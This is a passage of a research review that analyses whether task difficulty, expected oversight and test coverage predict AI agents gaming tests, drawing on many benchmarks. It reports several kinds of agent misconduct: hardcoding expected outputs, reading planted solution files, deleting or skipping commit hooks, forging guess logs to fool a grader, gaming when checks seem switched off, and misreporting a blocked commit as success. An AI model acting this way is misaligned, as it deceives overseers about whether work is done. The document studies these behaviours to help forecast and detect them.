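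The hard variants also changed more than the amount of work. Their tighter time and memory budgets count as added difficulty because they make an honest pass less likely. They also had more hidden checks, so the agent could verify less of its own work. The benchmark's results on chains of tasks suggest that this has a separate effect. The benchmark describes the available exploits as unchanged, but the hard variants contain more decoys, which a separate, hardened version of the benchmark removes along with cached answers because agents might misuse them. The extra decoys may therefore have given agents more opportunities to game the tests.

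Differences between models were larger than the effect of difficulty. Opus 4.5 and o3 each succeeded at about 88% of the tasks, so their abilities on these tasks must be similar, yet Opus 4.5 gamed 0% of the standard variants and o3 gamed 11.8%. The gap between difficulty and ability can't explain that difference. The benchmark's comparison of models with different training suggests that training might explain it.

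### Less data to learn from

The machine-learning tasks in *BAITBENCH* become harder when the agent has less data. In two of the three tasks, the agent predicts a number from 50 features. The features contain a real signal, but the agent can score better on the public test by looking up the answers of matching rows in the training set. In the third task, the labels are coin flips, so an honest agent should report that there is nothing to learn.

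Agents gamed the test 70.7% of the time with 100 rows of data, 52.7% with 10,000 and 47.9% with 100,000. *BAITBENCH* suggests that more data makes the honest signal easier to fit. This is plausible, since the smallest datasets leave only 80 rows for training a model with 50 features. But gaming didn't fall with dataset size on the task where rows from the same source appear in both the training and test sets, perhaps because the shortcut was still the easiest way to get a high score.

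The amount of data also affects how hard the shortcut is. With 100 rows, the public test for the coin-flip task has only 20 labels, and random guesses get at least 60% of them right about a quarter of the time. An agent that tries a few variations will soon find one that seems to work. With 10,000 rows, the test has 2,000 labels, and random guesses almost never reach 60%. So some of the fall in gaming on that task may come from the shortcut getting harder rather than the honest task getting easier.

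The difficulty of earlier training tasks may also affect how likely an agent is to game tests. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that training on an easier set of coding problems slowed the growth of reward hacking and reduced how much occurred. Doubling the length of training from 400 to 800 steps left the rates almost unchanged, which suggests that slower learning had not simply delayed the hacking. If this holds more widely, two agents with the same ability could game at different rates because one trained on problems that were too hard for it.

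### When agents give up instead

In one experiment, Qwen3-Coder-30B, a language model that doesn't reason at length before acting, showed no clear rise in gaming as the honest task got harder. The agent had to add a file to a small Python package and commit the change (save it to the project's history). It also had to install a hook, a script that blocks any commit while the code contains type errors, and fix any errors the hook found. The experimenters gave it packages with 10, 51 or 258 existing errors and ran each version 100 times. The agent could fix the errors, get around the hook by deleting or skipping it, or quit.

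| Type errors | Honest commits | Workarounds | Quit without committing | Workarounds as a share of commits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 25 | 58 | 63% |
| 51 | 0 | 33 | 64 | 100% |
| 258 | 0 | 22 | 76 | 100% |

A few runs in each row ended in other ways. Among all runs, gaming went from 25% to 33% and then down to 22%. Among runs that ended in a commit, it rose from 63% to 100% because the honest commits disappeared, while the number of workarounds barely changed. Looking only at commits would therefore exaggerate the effect of difficulty. The second figure helps someone decide whether to trust a commit, but it doesn't show that the agent became more inclined to game.

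The experiment can't rule out a modest effect. With 100 runs per version, it could reliably detect only changes of at least about 19 percentage points, more than twice the largest increase in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*.

Even the easiest version was too hard for this agent. It made an honest commit in 15% of runs, which would correspond to a difficulty gap of about 1.7 if every other outcome were a failure of ability. At gaps this large, the gaming rate should already be leveling off. An agent that gamed 30% of the tasks it couldn't finish honestly would have gamed about 26%, 30% and 30% of runs on the three versions. The data are too noisy to distinguish this pattern from a constant rate. A version with one or two errors would have been a better test, because the agent might have fixed those most of the time.

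Difficulty did affect how soon the agent gave up. Among runs that ended in quitting, the median length was 56 steps when there were 10 errors and 17 steps when there were 258. Only 1 of the 58 agents that quit with 10 errors had made no edits, compared with 71 of the 76 that quit with 258 errors. This is consistent with quitting becoming more attractive as a task becomes more obviously hopeless.

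But some of these agents did not quit honestly. In one run with 258 errors, the agent fixed nothing, saw the hook block its commit, and reported this as proof that the hook worked. This run counts as abandoned because the agent made no commit, but a grader who read only the final message might have passed it. If many runs ended this way, a broader definition of gaming could show the rate rising with difficulty instead of staying flat.

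A further test varied the credit the agent expected for partial work on the 258-error version. With a prompt where only a clean commit earned credit, the agent started repairs and checked them in 1 of 100 runs. With a prompt where credit was proportional to the number of errors fixed, it did so in 41. There were 12 workarounds in both cases, so the increase in honest work came from runs in which the agent would otherwise have given up.

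### When the shortcut requires solving the task

Difficulty can also reduce gaming. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues took 80 easy and 80 hard programming problems from LiveCodeBench and made one test for each subtly wrong. The agent had three attempts, saw each test's result after every attempt, and could end the session without submitting anything. The researchers counted a run as gamed if the final program passed every test, including the wrong one.

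On average, the easy problems, but not the hard ones, were among the three most heavily gamed of the eight settings. Agents could have gamed the easy problems more without being more willing to, because passing every test usually requires solving the real problem and then adding a special case for the wrong test. An agent that can't solve the problem will fail the other tests, however willing it is to cheat on the wrong one.

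If solving the problem and being willing to cheat are independent, then

P(gaming) = σ(θ − β) × P(willing to add the special case).

With a willingness of 50%, the agent games 44% of problems at a difficulty gap of −2, 25% at a gap of 0 and 6% at a gap of 2. The gap would still predict gaming, but a larger gap would mean less gaming. A forecaster who had estimated a positive slope from Tower of Hanoi would rank these problems in reverse order.

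Counting attempts to game tests would separate an agent's willingness to game them from its success. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also had a language model check the final programs for hard-coded cases, whether or not the programs passed. This comes closer to measuring what the agent tried to do, but it misses an agent that gave up before reaching the incorrect test.

### Tasks with no honest solution

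If difficulty drives gaming, an impossible task should produce the most gaming. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests of existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. It either gives one test the wrong expected output or adds a test that directly conflicts with an existing one. Agents are told to follow the instructions over the tests and to stop if a test is flawed, so any pass counts as gaming.

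GPT-5 gamed 76% of SWE-bench-based tasks that had one wrong test, 54% of those that had conflicting tests, and 2.9% of LiveCodeBench problems that had one wrong test. The difficulty gap is effectively infinite in all three cases. The SWE-bench agents had more tools and larger codebases, which may explain some of the difference. Zhong and colleagues found that adding tools increased gaming for most models.

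The wording of the instructions mattered even more. On LiveCodeBench problems with conflicting tests, GPT-5 gamed 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% under the strictest ones. Its performance on the original, solvable problems did not differ significantly between instructions. An item response model fitted to the results on the original problems would therefore have estimated about the same ability under each set of instructions, and those estimates would not have revealed the difference in gaming.

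Letting agents try again after a failed submission had a smaller effect, raising gaming on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38% on average across the models. Some agents may turn to gaming after honest attempts fail, as the argument for the gap predicts. But how often failure leads to gaming seems to depend heavily on the agent's other options. When Zhong and colleagues gave agents an explicit way to stop and ask for human help, GPT-5's rate on these tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

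Zhong and colleagues found that agents gamed the impossible version of a SWE-bench task more often when the original task was easier, although they had also expected that harder tasks might lead to more gaming. They suggest that an agent may need to understand a large codebase before it can take even a shortcut. As with the LiveCodeBench problems, the agent usually has to fix the real bug to pass the remaining tests, so the difficulty of the original task measures part of the work needed to game its impossible version.

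More recent models behaved differently on a small set of similar tasks. *The Troy Moment* gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash seven impossible SWE-bench tasks under several sets of instructions and tools. In some runs, the prompt also mentioned that another agent had edited the tests. No agent changed a protected test in the 150 valid runs where nobody claimed to authorize an edit. When a message falsely claimed that a person had given permission, agents edited the tests in 3 of 52 runs. Fable usually reported the problem to a human under the strict instructions, and usually just stopped when its instructions told it to.

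These results show that a very large difficulty gap doesn't always lead to gaming, but they don't show that the newer models never game such tasks. The prompt told the agents that the tests contradicted each other, so they didn't have to work out for themselves that honest work would fail. *The Troy Moment* also counted only edits to the protected tests. In *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5 and o3 often gamed in ways that don't require editing the test file, such as writing code that recognized a particular test or making a value compare as equal to anything.

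*The Troy Moment* also tried five tasks that take people more than an hour. Agents used more turns and tools on them and made one more edit to a protected test. The 40 valid runs, four of them from Gemini, are too few to show whether difficulty changed the gaming rate.

### What the agent expects the checks to catch

Other experiments changed the agent's beliefs about oversight but not the task's difficulty. In one, DeepSeek v4 Pro had to make a dashboard draw its charts in under 150 milliseconds without changing how they looked. The automated test for both requirements was temporarily switched off. The agent was supposed to mark its work as ready only if it met the time limit. Most models met the limit about a third of the time.

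In one run, the agent met the limit by changing the charts, after noting that the automated checks wouldn't catch this. The experimenters restarted the run many times from shortly before that decision. The gaming disappeared when they added a message that the test was running again. A message that the test was still off had little effect, so the agent wasn't just reacting to a reminder about testing. This kind of gaming was rare, occurring in 2 of 77 ordinary runs, but the experiment shows that expecting not to be caught can be a cause.

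We would expect this from an agent that compares its options, because a shortcut that the checks will catch is worth very little. The same model also responded to how much honest work would score. On an impossible task with one wrong test out of six, it hardcoded the expected answers more often when failing any test meant a score of zero than when each passing test earned credit, which would still give an honest program five sixths. In both experiments, the gaming rate changed even though the difficulty gap stayed the same.

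Expecting a check didn't always discourage the agent. In another dashboard run, the timing measurements were unreliable, and the agent persuaded itself that the program would probably meet the limit on a quieter machine. It marked the work as ready in 73 of 96 restarts. When told the test was running again, it did so in 55 of 57. It seems to have believed, or half believed, its own estimate, and was willing to have the test check it. A forecast that treats gaming as a calculated risk would miss cases like this.

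Agents can also respond to a check by gaming it. GPT-OSS-120B had to find a secret number from unreliable hints, but could cheat by reading the answer from a file. It cheated in 41 of 98 runs when only the final answer counted, and in 45 of 94 when it expected a grader to review a log of its guesses. In 26 of those 45 runs, it put invented guesses in the log. It cheated substantially less when it expected a grader to review every command, including file reads.

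### From difficulty levels to a difficulty gap

The games and the longer tasks give good evidence that difficulty can cause gaming, since the same agents gamed more when the honest task took more work. The other experiments show that more difficulty can reduce gaming when an agent has to solve most of the task before it can use the shortcut, and that an agent that can easily stop may give up instead of gaming the tests. A forecaster can often check for both conditions by reading the task and its tests before any run.

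None of these experiments placed its tasks on a fitted ability scale, so we can't use them to estimate the slope k for a forecast. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, o3's increase of 0.60 implies a slope of 0.6 if the hard variants are one unit harder than the standard ones, but 0.2 if they are three units harder. For a task two units harder than the standard variants, o3's predicted rate of gaming is 31% with the first slope and 17% with the second.

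An experimenter could find the missing scale by running the same agents on the same levels without the shortcut, then fitting an item response model to their honest passes. Roth and colleagues already report how often each agent wins the games it doesn't hack, but those win rates would overstate an agent's ability if it mainly hacks games it would otherwise lose.

Even with that scale, the slope would measure only the effect of changing the task. A pure gap model also requires ability to have an equal and opposite effect. Testing that would take agents with different ability but a similar propensity to game tests, such as different sizes of one model trained with the same methods.

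## Gaming and difficulty in recorded benchmark runs

Most benchmarks contain easy and hard tasks, so researchers can compare gaming between the two without changing the tasks. These tasks are usually closer to real work than Wordle or Tower of Hanoi. But hard tasks tend to differ from easy ones in other ways, such as how long they take and whether they contain a shortcut.

### Terminal tasks with a planted answer

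*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* adds a folder named "admin" to each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. The folder holds the reference solution and the grading tests, and software logs any attempt to read them. Five agents each attempted every task once under each of five prompts, for a total of 2,225 runs.

The analysis of difficulty uses only runs in which the prompt warned of a possible vulnerability and told the agent to avoid it. Agents read the planted files in 113 of the 434 finished runs (26%). The paper sorts tasks by how long agents took to solve them. On average, 40 tasks took up to five minutes and 27 took five to fifteen, while the rest took longer or were never solved. Agents gamed the slower tasks more often.

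The solving times come from separate passing runs by the same five agents, with a stricter prompt that forbade reading the folder. This keeps most gamed passes out of the difficulty measure, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still read the files in 16% of its runs with that prompt, which may have made some tasks look quick. The average also leaves out agents that failed, so a task that only one fast agent can solve may count as easier than a task that every agent solves slowly. The times also include waiting for the computer. The hard group includes compiling a large program and training an image classifier, which can be slow without being difficult.

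Gemini also accounts for 52 of the 113 gamed runs. The paper averages over all five agents, so the trend may mostly describe Gemini.

The timing of the gaming fits less well with the idea that agents game only after honest attempts fail. Most first reads came in the first half of the run, and half came in the first quarter. If agents had the same small chance of gaming at every step, only about a quarter of first reads would come that early. The paper reports 160 runs for this analysis but only 113 gamed runs in its totals, so the timing data may include runs with other prompts.

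Many agents probably found the folder while looking around at the start. Reading the tests was more common than reading the solution, and an agent might read the tests first and then do a lot of honest work. Early gaming could still depend on difficulty if the agent judges a task to be hard as soon as it reads the description, but the log can't show whether that happens.

In two runs with other prompts, Claude Opus 5 consulted reference material, but only the second run looks like a response to difficulty. The first was on a task that agents usually solve in under five minutes. The model read the reference implementation in the test file to avoid guessing at details, said so in its final report, and offered to redo the work without the file. The second was on a password-cracking task, where the model looked up the reference method after working out that its search would take hours.

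The paper also tested four of the agents on *ImpossibleBench* and *EvilGenie*. They gamed 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks in the first and at most 2% of the contest problems in the second. This appears to strongly support the difficulty gap, since the impossible tasks have no honest solutions and current agents probably find the contest problems fairly easy. However, the agents' ranking by how often they gamed changed from one test to another, as it did in CheatBench. GLM-5.2 gamed more than the other three when the shortcut was a planted folder, but less than they did on *ImpossibleBench*.

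### Tasks at the edge of an agent's ability

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave eight models 20 tasks from Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM, three large open-source projects. The models could read the code but not change it, and Gui had removed the published fix from the environment. Gui therefore counted attempts to find the fix, such as searching the repository's history for later changes or scanning the rest of the disk. At least one model made such an attempt on 18 of the 20 tasks.

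Gui measured a task's difficulty by the standard deviation of its reward over repeated runs. More models tended to go looking for the answer on tasks with a larger spread. For example, no model did so on a task with a spread of 0.64, which was to correct an email address in a copyright notice. Three models did so on a task with a spread of 0.80, and seven on a task with a spread of 1.03.

Gui concludes that the attempts are concentrated on the hardest problems, but a large spread does not mark the hardest problems. If a run scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). In the Rasch model, this gives:

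| Difficulty gap (β − θ) | Chance of passing | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 98% | 0.13 |
| −2 | 88% | 0.32 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.32 |
| 4 | 2% | 0.13 |

The spread is largest when θ = β and small when a task is far too hard or far too easy. Gui selected tasks with a large spread, so the finding is about tasks at the edge of the models' ability. The study can't show whether attempts keep rising on harder tasks or fall as agents give up.

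The reported spreads also exceed 0.5, the largest spread possible when every score is 0 or 1, so the rewards must use a different scale. If that scale has only two possible scores, the spread would still peak at an even chance of success, but partial credit could move the peak.

This result has other limitations. Gui chose tasks that were hard enough to trigger gaming, so the sample partly depends on the outcome. Agents may also run more commands on harder tasks, which gives the detection rules more to match. Gui acknowledges that the flagged searches of installed packages on one task, a build failure, were probably ordinary engineering. Those searches were the only flagged behavior from Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui ran on the same tasks as a baseline.

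Gui reports that models usually start honestly and begin searching when they get stuck, the opposite of the timing in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. This may be because looking takes less effort in that benchmark, where the planted folder sits in the agent's own directory. Gui's agents had to search version-control data for a fix that was not there. One of Gui's two detailed examples, however, doesn't fit the usual order. GLM-5.3 Flash recalled that FFmpeg's developers had already fixed the bug, tried to download their code, and worked out its own fix only when that failed.

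### One shortcut at every level of difficulty

A set of logic puzzles separates difficulty from opportunity better than either of these benchmarks, although it tests single answers instead of agent runs. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026), a model reads descriptions of trains labeled eastbound or westbound and must write a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car." A model can instead list the eastbound trains by name, which satisfies a checker that only tests those trains. The researchers detect this by renaming the trains and checking the answer again, because a real rule still works after the renaming and a list of names does not.

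Helff and colleagues found 40 shortcut answers in the ten easier difficulty levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. The same shortcut is available on every puzzle, and the levels are based on puzzle complexity, not on the models' results.

The *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard* gives results for 56 model configurations on four tiers of 250 puzzles each. The table below shows five of these configurations on the two harder tiers. Accuracy counts only genuine rules, so every gamed answer counts as a failure to solve the puzzle. The words in brackets are reasoning settings.

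| Model | Accuracy, medium → hard | Gaming rate among all answers | Gaming rate among failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano (medium) | 12% → 3% | 59% → 74% | 67% → 76% |
| o3 Mini | 43% → 10% | 15% → 41% | 27% → 45% |
| GPT-5 Mini (high) | 74% → 44% | 9% → 24% | 35% → 42% |
| GPT-OSS 120B (medium) | 26% → 5% | 8% → 14% | 11% → 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% → 18% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

For GPT-5 Mini, the gaming rate rises by a factor of 2.6 among all answers but only 1.2 among failures. Most of the increase therefore comes from the model failing more often rather than gaming a larger share of its failures. For o3 Mini, both rates rise substantially. These figures don't measure what a model would have done without the shortcut, and it might have been able to solve some of the puzzles it gamed.

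The last row shows how much propensity matters. Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3 Mini have similar accuracy in every tier, but o3 Mini gamed 140 of the 1,000 puzzles and Gemini gamed none. Thirty of the 56 configurations never gamed, so no measure of difficulty could improve a forecast for them.

For the four models in the table that did game, ranking each model's answers by difficulty tier alone gives an AUC between 0.80 and 0.86, calculated from the leaderboard's counts. This is a good result, but much of it comes from the easiest puzzles, which these models almost always solve. Within the two harder tiers, the AUC falls to between 0.57 and 0.66. An auditor could therefore use difficulty to decide which answers to skip, but it would help much less in choosing among the rest. A fitted difficulty for each puzzle might do better than four broad tiers.

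### Does gaming fall or move to harder tasks?

*EvilGenie* (Gabor and colleagues) found no significant trend in gaming over time across all models. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, newer and more capable ones gamed less, though they might still game tasks harder than those in the benchmark.

A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose every model games 1% of runs at a difficulty gap of −2, 5% at a gap of 0 and 20% at a gap of 2. Half of the benchmark's tasks have difficulty 0 and half have difficulty 2. An older model with θ = 0 games 12.5% of its runs, and a newer one with θ = 2 games 3%. The newer model's rate is about three quarters lower, although both models game equally often at any given gap.

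A researcher could test which explanation is right by adding tasks with a difficulty of 4, where the newer model's gap is 2. If the model games 20% of those runs, the gaming has moved to harder tasks. If it games only 5%, the newer model games less often at the same relative difficulty. The new tasks would need the same kind of shortcut as the old ones, and enough agents would have to attempt both sets to put all the difficulties on one scale. *EvilGenie*'s design would help with the first requirement, because every problem comes with the same kind of readable and editable test file.

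The comparison also needs many tasks beyond the newer model's ability. The security benchmark from Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues has 66 such tasks for its strongest agent, or 264 runs at four attempts each. If the agent gamed 2% of those runs, there would be about five cases, far too few to compare the agent with an older model.

Any trend with difficulty also depends on how researchers detect gaming. In *EvilGenie*, 14 submissions passed the visible tests but failed held-out ones. The researchers reviewed them and judged that seven were gamed, three were heuristic solutions, and four were honest programs that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Language-model judges did better than the held-out tests. On problems with clear specifications, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case, and two other judges made no errors. However, the 308 submissions used to compare the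 judges included only 12 confirmed cases, and people mostly reviewed submissions that some detector had already flagged.

False alarms on honest mistakes can make gaming seem to depend on difficulty when it doesn't. Suppose an agent games 1% of runs on every problem, and a detector also flags 5% of the agent's honest failures. If the agent honestly fails 10% of runs on easy problems and 60% on hard ones, the measured gaming rate will be 1.5% on the easy problems and 4% on the hard ones.

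A study that looks only at passing runs will miss failed attempts to game the tests. For example, at least two of Claude Code's three hardcoded solutions to clear problems failed even the visible tests. If failed attempts at gaming are more common on hard problems, the study will miss more gaming there.

Gabor and colleagues also caution that agents had only ten minutes per problem, which may have been too short for some to determine that they couldn't solve it.

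### Harder tasks with less gaming

Some comparisons show the opposite. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained small open models on arithmetic puzzles that came with a checking program the models could edit. Some of the models learned to rewrite the checker or change the puzzle. The researchers then gave three of the trained models ordinary programming problems from HumanEval and the harder LeetCodeDataset.

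| Model after training | Gaming rate on HumanEval | Gaming rate on LeetCodeDataset |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17% | 10% |

The table gives gaming rates as a share of solutions that passed the visible tests. If a model gamed the same share of all its attempts on both sets, this rate should be higher on the harder set, because there would be fewer honest passes. For example, gaming in 10% of attempts is 14% of passes when another 60% of attempts pass honestly, but 33% when only 20% do. The rate fell instead, so if the models passed less often on LeetCodeDataset, their gaming rate among all attempts must have fallen proportionally more than the table shows.

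Khalifa and colleagues suggest that gaming is harder on harder problems. This makes sense for a trick that needs a partly working program, but less so for returning memorized answers to three visible tests. The two sets may differ in other ways that affect gaming. The same paper reports that OpenAI's o4-mini, which wrote the solutions used to train the smaller models, sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a correct answer. This fits the usual explanation of gaming. About 1.2% of its solutions that passed the checker were gamed.

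The pattern is more complicated on two programming benchmarks. In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) ran three models on SWE-bench Multilingual and the harder DeepSWE. Three language-model judges looked for attempts to obtain the answer, for example by downloading the project's later code. The pass rates below come from runs with a stricter prompt that nearly eliminated successful shortcuts, so they better reflect honest ability. The other columns come from runs with the standard prompt. Each cell gives the figure for SWE-bench Multilingual first, then the one for DeepSWE.

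| Model | Pass rate with strict prompt | Runs with an attempt | Runs with a successful attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 73% → 45% | 61% → 89% | 44% → 17% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 75% → 60% | 85% → 56% | 71% → 6% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 77% → 60% | 90% → 75% | 79% → 7% |

DeepSeek attempted to game more often on the harder benchmark, while the other two models did so less often. DeepSeek is also the only model that passed less than half of the DeepSWE tasks, so it may be the only one for which the typical DeepSWE task was too hard. That would fit the gap argument, but three models are too few to establish it.

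The last column shows that successful gaming fell for all three models, probably because published answers are harder to find for DeepSWE's original tasks. Counting only successful attempts would make DeepSeek appear to game less on hard tasks, when it actually tried more often and succeeded less.

Gaming rates vary even more across the machine-learning tasks in *BAITBENCH*. Agents gamed 82.5% of runs on the task where the same people or devices appear in the training and test data, 72.5% on the task with near-duplicate rows, and 16.3% on the task with random labels. No honest method can do better than chance on random labels, so a forecast based on the probability of honest success would predict the most gaming there.

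Part of the difference comes from the judging rules. On the random-label task, agents often read the test labels and used them to compare models, but the rules counted this as gaming only if the submitted program itself depended on the leak. The two judges also disagreed more on this task, with rates of 11.7% and 21.0%. The shortcuts also differ. In the other two tasks, agents can look up a matching row, which takes little effort and may look like ordinary modeling. DeepSeek V4 Pro questioned whether its method was valid in 1.1% of the runs that the judges counted as gaming, and described the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9% of them.

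### Gaming labels for a benchmark with fitted difficulties

GSO, a benchmark in which agents speed up existing programs, comes closest to having all the data needed to plot gaming against fitted difficulty. Shetty and Jain (2025) built a detector that gives GPT-5 the tests, an expert's solution and the agent's solution, has it judge repeatedly whether the agent gamed the tests, and takes the majority verdict. In one gamed solution, an agent made a library faster by deleting the code that lets users save certain objects, and the tests still passed because none of them covered saving those objects.

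On average, the detector flagged 30% of attempts, and 18% of all attempts were flagged and passed the correctness tests. When attempts also had to meet the benchmark's speed target, flagged passes fell to between 1% and 5% of attempts, because crude tricks rarely make a program fast enough. A stricter target makes both the honest task and these shortcuts harder.

Most gamed attempts on GSO count as failures, so they should distort its difficulty estimates less than gamed passes do on other benchmarks. Ge and colleagues have already fitted a Rasch model to GSO, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *GSO* page has a table of results for 21 models on 102 tasks. If the detector flagged 30% of the attempts in a table of that size, researchers could compare more than 600 gamed runs with task difficulty.

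Nobody appears to have published that comparison. GSO's leaderboard shows each model's score after penalties for gaming, but plotting gaming against difficulty requires a label for every attempt showing whether it gamed the test. GSO released its logs and transcripts in December 2025, so a researcher could rerun a detector on them and use the results to test all three predictors together.

### What these correlations can support

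A correlation between difficulty and gaming can be useful for forecasting even if difficulty doesn't cause gaming. Suppose agents game half of all tasks that contain a shortcut, however hard the task is. If 20% of a benchmark's easy tasks and 60% of its hard tasks contain one, the gaming rates will be 10% and 30%. Difficulty would help predict gaming on new tasks from the same benchmark. On another benchmark where shortcuts are more common in easy tasks, the same forecast would rank the tasks backwards.

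I give more weight to benchmarks where every task has the same shortcut. The train puzzles and *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* meet this condition, and both show more gaming on harder tasks. Comparisons between separate benchmarks, such as HumanEval and LeetCodeDataset, are weaker evidence for or against this pattern because both the tasks and the shortcuts differ.

Even when every task has the same shortcut, longer runs may explain part of the trend, as in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*. A researcher could check this by comparing how often agents game within the first ten steps of easy and hard tasks. If the rates differ that early, run length can't explain the difference.

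## Test coverage as a predictor

An agent that skips part of a task can pass only if no test checks that part. Gaming may therefore be more likely where the tests check less of the required behavior, and a forecaster can look for these gaps before any agent attempts the task. But programmers measure coverage in several ways, which can give different results for the same tests.

### How the measures of coverage differ

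Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that run during the tests. Branch coverage is the share of branches that run, where an if statement has one branch for each outcome. Neither measures whether the tests would detect a mistake. Mutation testing measures this by inserting small faults into the program one at a time. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) counts a fault as caught if a test passes on the original program and fails on the altered one. The mutation score is the share of faults that the tests catch. Specification coverage is the share of required behaviors that the tests check.

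Suppose a shop has four requirements for its prices. Members get 10% off orders of $100 or more, members pay full price for smaller orders, non-members always pay full price, and a negative total causes an error. An agent writes this function:

```
def price(total, member):
    if member and total >= 100:
        return total * 0.9
    return total
```

The first two tests check that a member pays $180 for a $200 order and that a non-member pays $200 for it. They run every line and both branches. Five possible faults are changing ">=" to ">", "and" to "or", 100 to 101, or 0.9 to 1.9, and making the last line return nothing. The two tests catch three of these but miss both changes to the threshold, because neither order is close to $100. With two more tests, for member orders of $100 and $99, the suite catches all five.

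| Tests | Line coverage | Branch coverage | Mutation score | Specification coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two | 100% | 100% | 60% | 50% |
| All four | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |

Even the larger test set includes no negative total, and the function has no code to handle one. Mutation testing can't reveal the omission because it alters only existing code. The agent may have forgotten the requirement, or it may have seen that no test checked it, and the program would be the same in either case.

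*TestJack* describes this kind of gap formally. Writing B(X) for the behavior that X fixes, it assumes that

B(tests) ⊆ B(task description) ⊆ B(reference solution).

A program that passes can then be wrong only in behavior that the description requires and the tests don't check. (Tests that demand more than the description does, like the contest problem with one accepted pair of numbers, break the assumption.)

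Line coverage and mutation score also depend on which program the tests run on. Before an agent starts, they can only be measured on the reference solution. Afterwards, they can be measured on the agent's own program, but the result can be misleading. The hash-table "compiler" from *SpecBench* would probably have high line coverage, since looking up the test inputs runs nearly all of its code.

Researchers disagree about how well coverage and mutation scores predict whether tests will catch even ordinary bugs. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites earlier work in which coverage correlated only weakly with fault detection once the number of tests was held constant, and it treats mutation analysis as the stronger criterion. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) re-examined the question with about 100,000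 tests that language models wrote for Java methods with known bugs. Both measures were informative when the models wrote the tests from correct code. When the code already contained the bug, coverage became unreliable and mutation analysis did not apply. A benchmark designer with a correct reference solution can therefore make better use of these measures than someone who has only the agent's code.

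### Larger programs with thinner tests

*SpecBench* provides the most data on how coverage and program size relate to test results. Zhao and colleagues gave agents 30 programming tasks, with reference versions ranging from about 1,500 lines for a JSON parser to about 110,000 for an operating system kernel. Only the held-out tests, which the agents can't see, combine features. The score gap is the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate.

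Agents usually passed nearly all the visible tests, but the score gap grew with program size. The gap's 90th percentile, the value that only one run in ten exceeded, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points on programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points on programs over 25,000. The fit is loose (R² = 0.21), so program size is a poor predictor of the gap in any single run.

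In the benchmark's summary figures, longer programs also have fewer visible tests relative to their length. The last column below divides the average number of visible tests by the average program length.

| Task size | Tasks | Average lines in the reference program | Average visible tests | Visible tests per thousand lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 9 | 5,100 | 53 | 10 |
| Medium | 13 | 13,800 | 66 | 5 |
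| Long | 8 | 45,600 | 54 | 1 |

The number of visible tests barely changes with program size, so a plot of the score gap against test density would look roughly like a mirror image of the plot against size. Longer programs are also harder to write, so the trend can't show whether low test density, difficulty or both are responsible.

A few tasks could help separate the effects of test coverage and program size. The GNU Make task has 159 visible tests for 20,000 lines, while the Git task has 25 for 10,000, so the larger program has about three times as many tests per line. If coverage matters more than size, agents should show a larger score gap on Git. Tests per line is a rough measure of specification coverage, though, because a hundred tests could all check the same feature.

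Zhao and colleagues attribute the trend more to the growing number of ways parts can interact than to the difficulty of each part. A program with 10 features has 45 pairs of features, and one with 100 features has 4,950. If each feature has one test and no pair does, the tests check 18% of the features and pairs in the first program and 2% in the second. An agent can then pass by building each feature separately, without the shared structure that would let the features work together.

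Zhao and colleagues also tested coverage by adding visible tests that combine features while keeping the held-out tests the same. The score gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler task, and barely changed on several others. If thin coverage alone caused the gap, it should have fallen on every task. They conclude that richer tests help an agent that could do the work but wasn't getting the right feedback, and can backfire when combining the features is too hard for the agent. If so, the effect of coverage depends on the difficulty gap.

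The database result is less impressive than it looks because the task has only 11 held-out tests. Each is worth 9 points, so the whole improvement is about three tests per run.

A C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision shows why the number of tests can mislead. Its developers tested it against a standard suite of more than 900 C programs, and it passes all of them. On *SpecBench*, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all of that difference came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected but accepted. The developers' suite contains only valid programs, so someone who compared it with the C specification could have predicted this failure exactly. The failure doesn't look like gaming, because the developers had never tested the compiler on invalid code.

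### Bugs that look like gaming

In *SpecBench*, Zhao and colleagues measured general capability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Strong and weak models passed almost the same share of visible tests, but the weak ones passed far fewer held-out tests, so their score gaps were larger. Coverage can't explain this difference, since every model faced the same tests. A forecast based on coverage alone would give every agent the same probability of gaming the tests on a given task.

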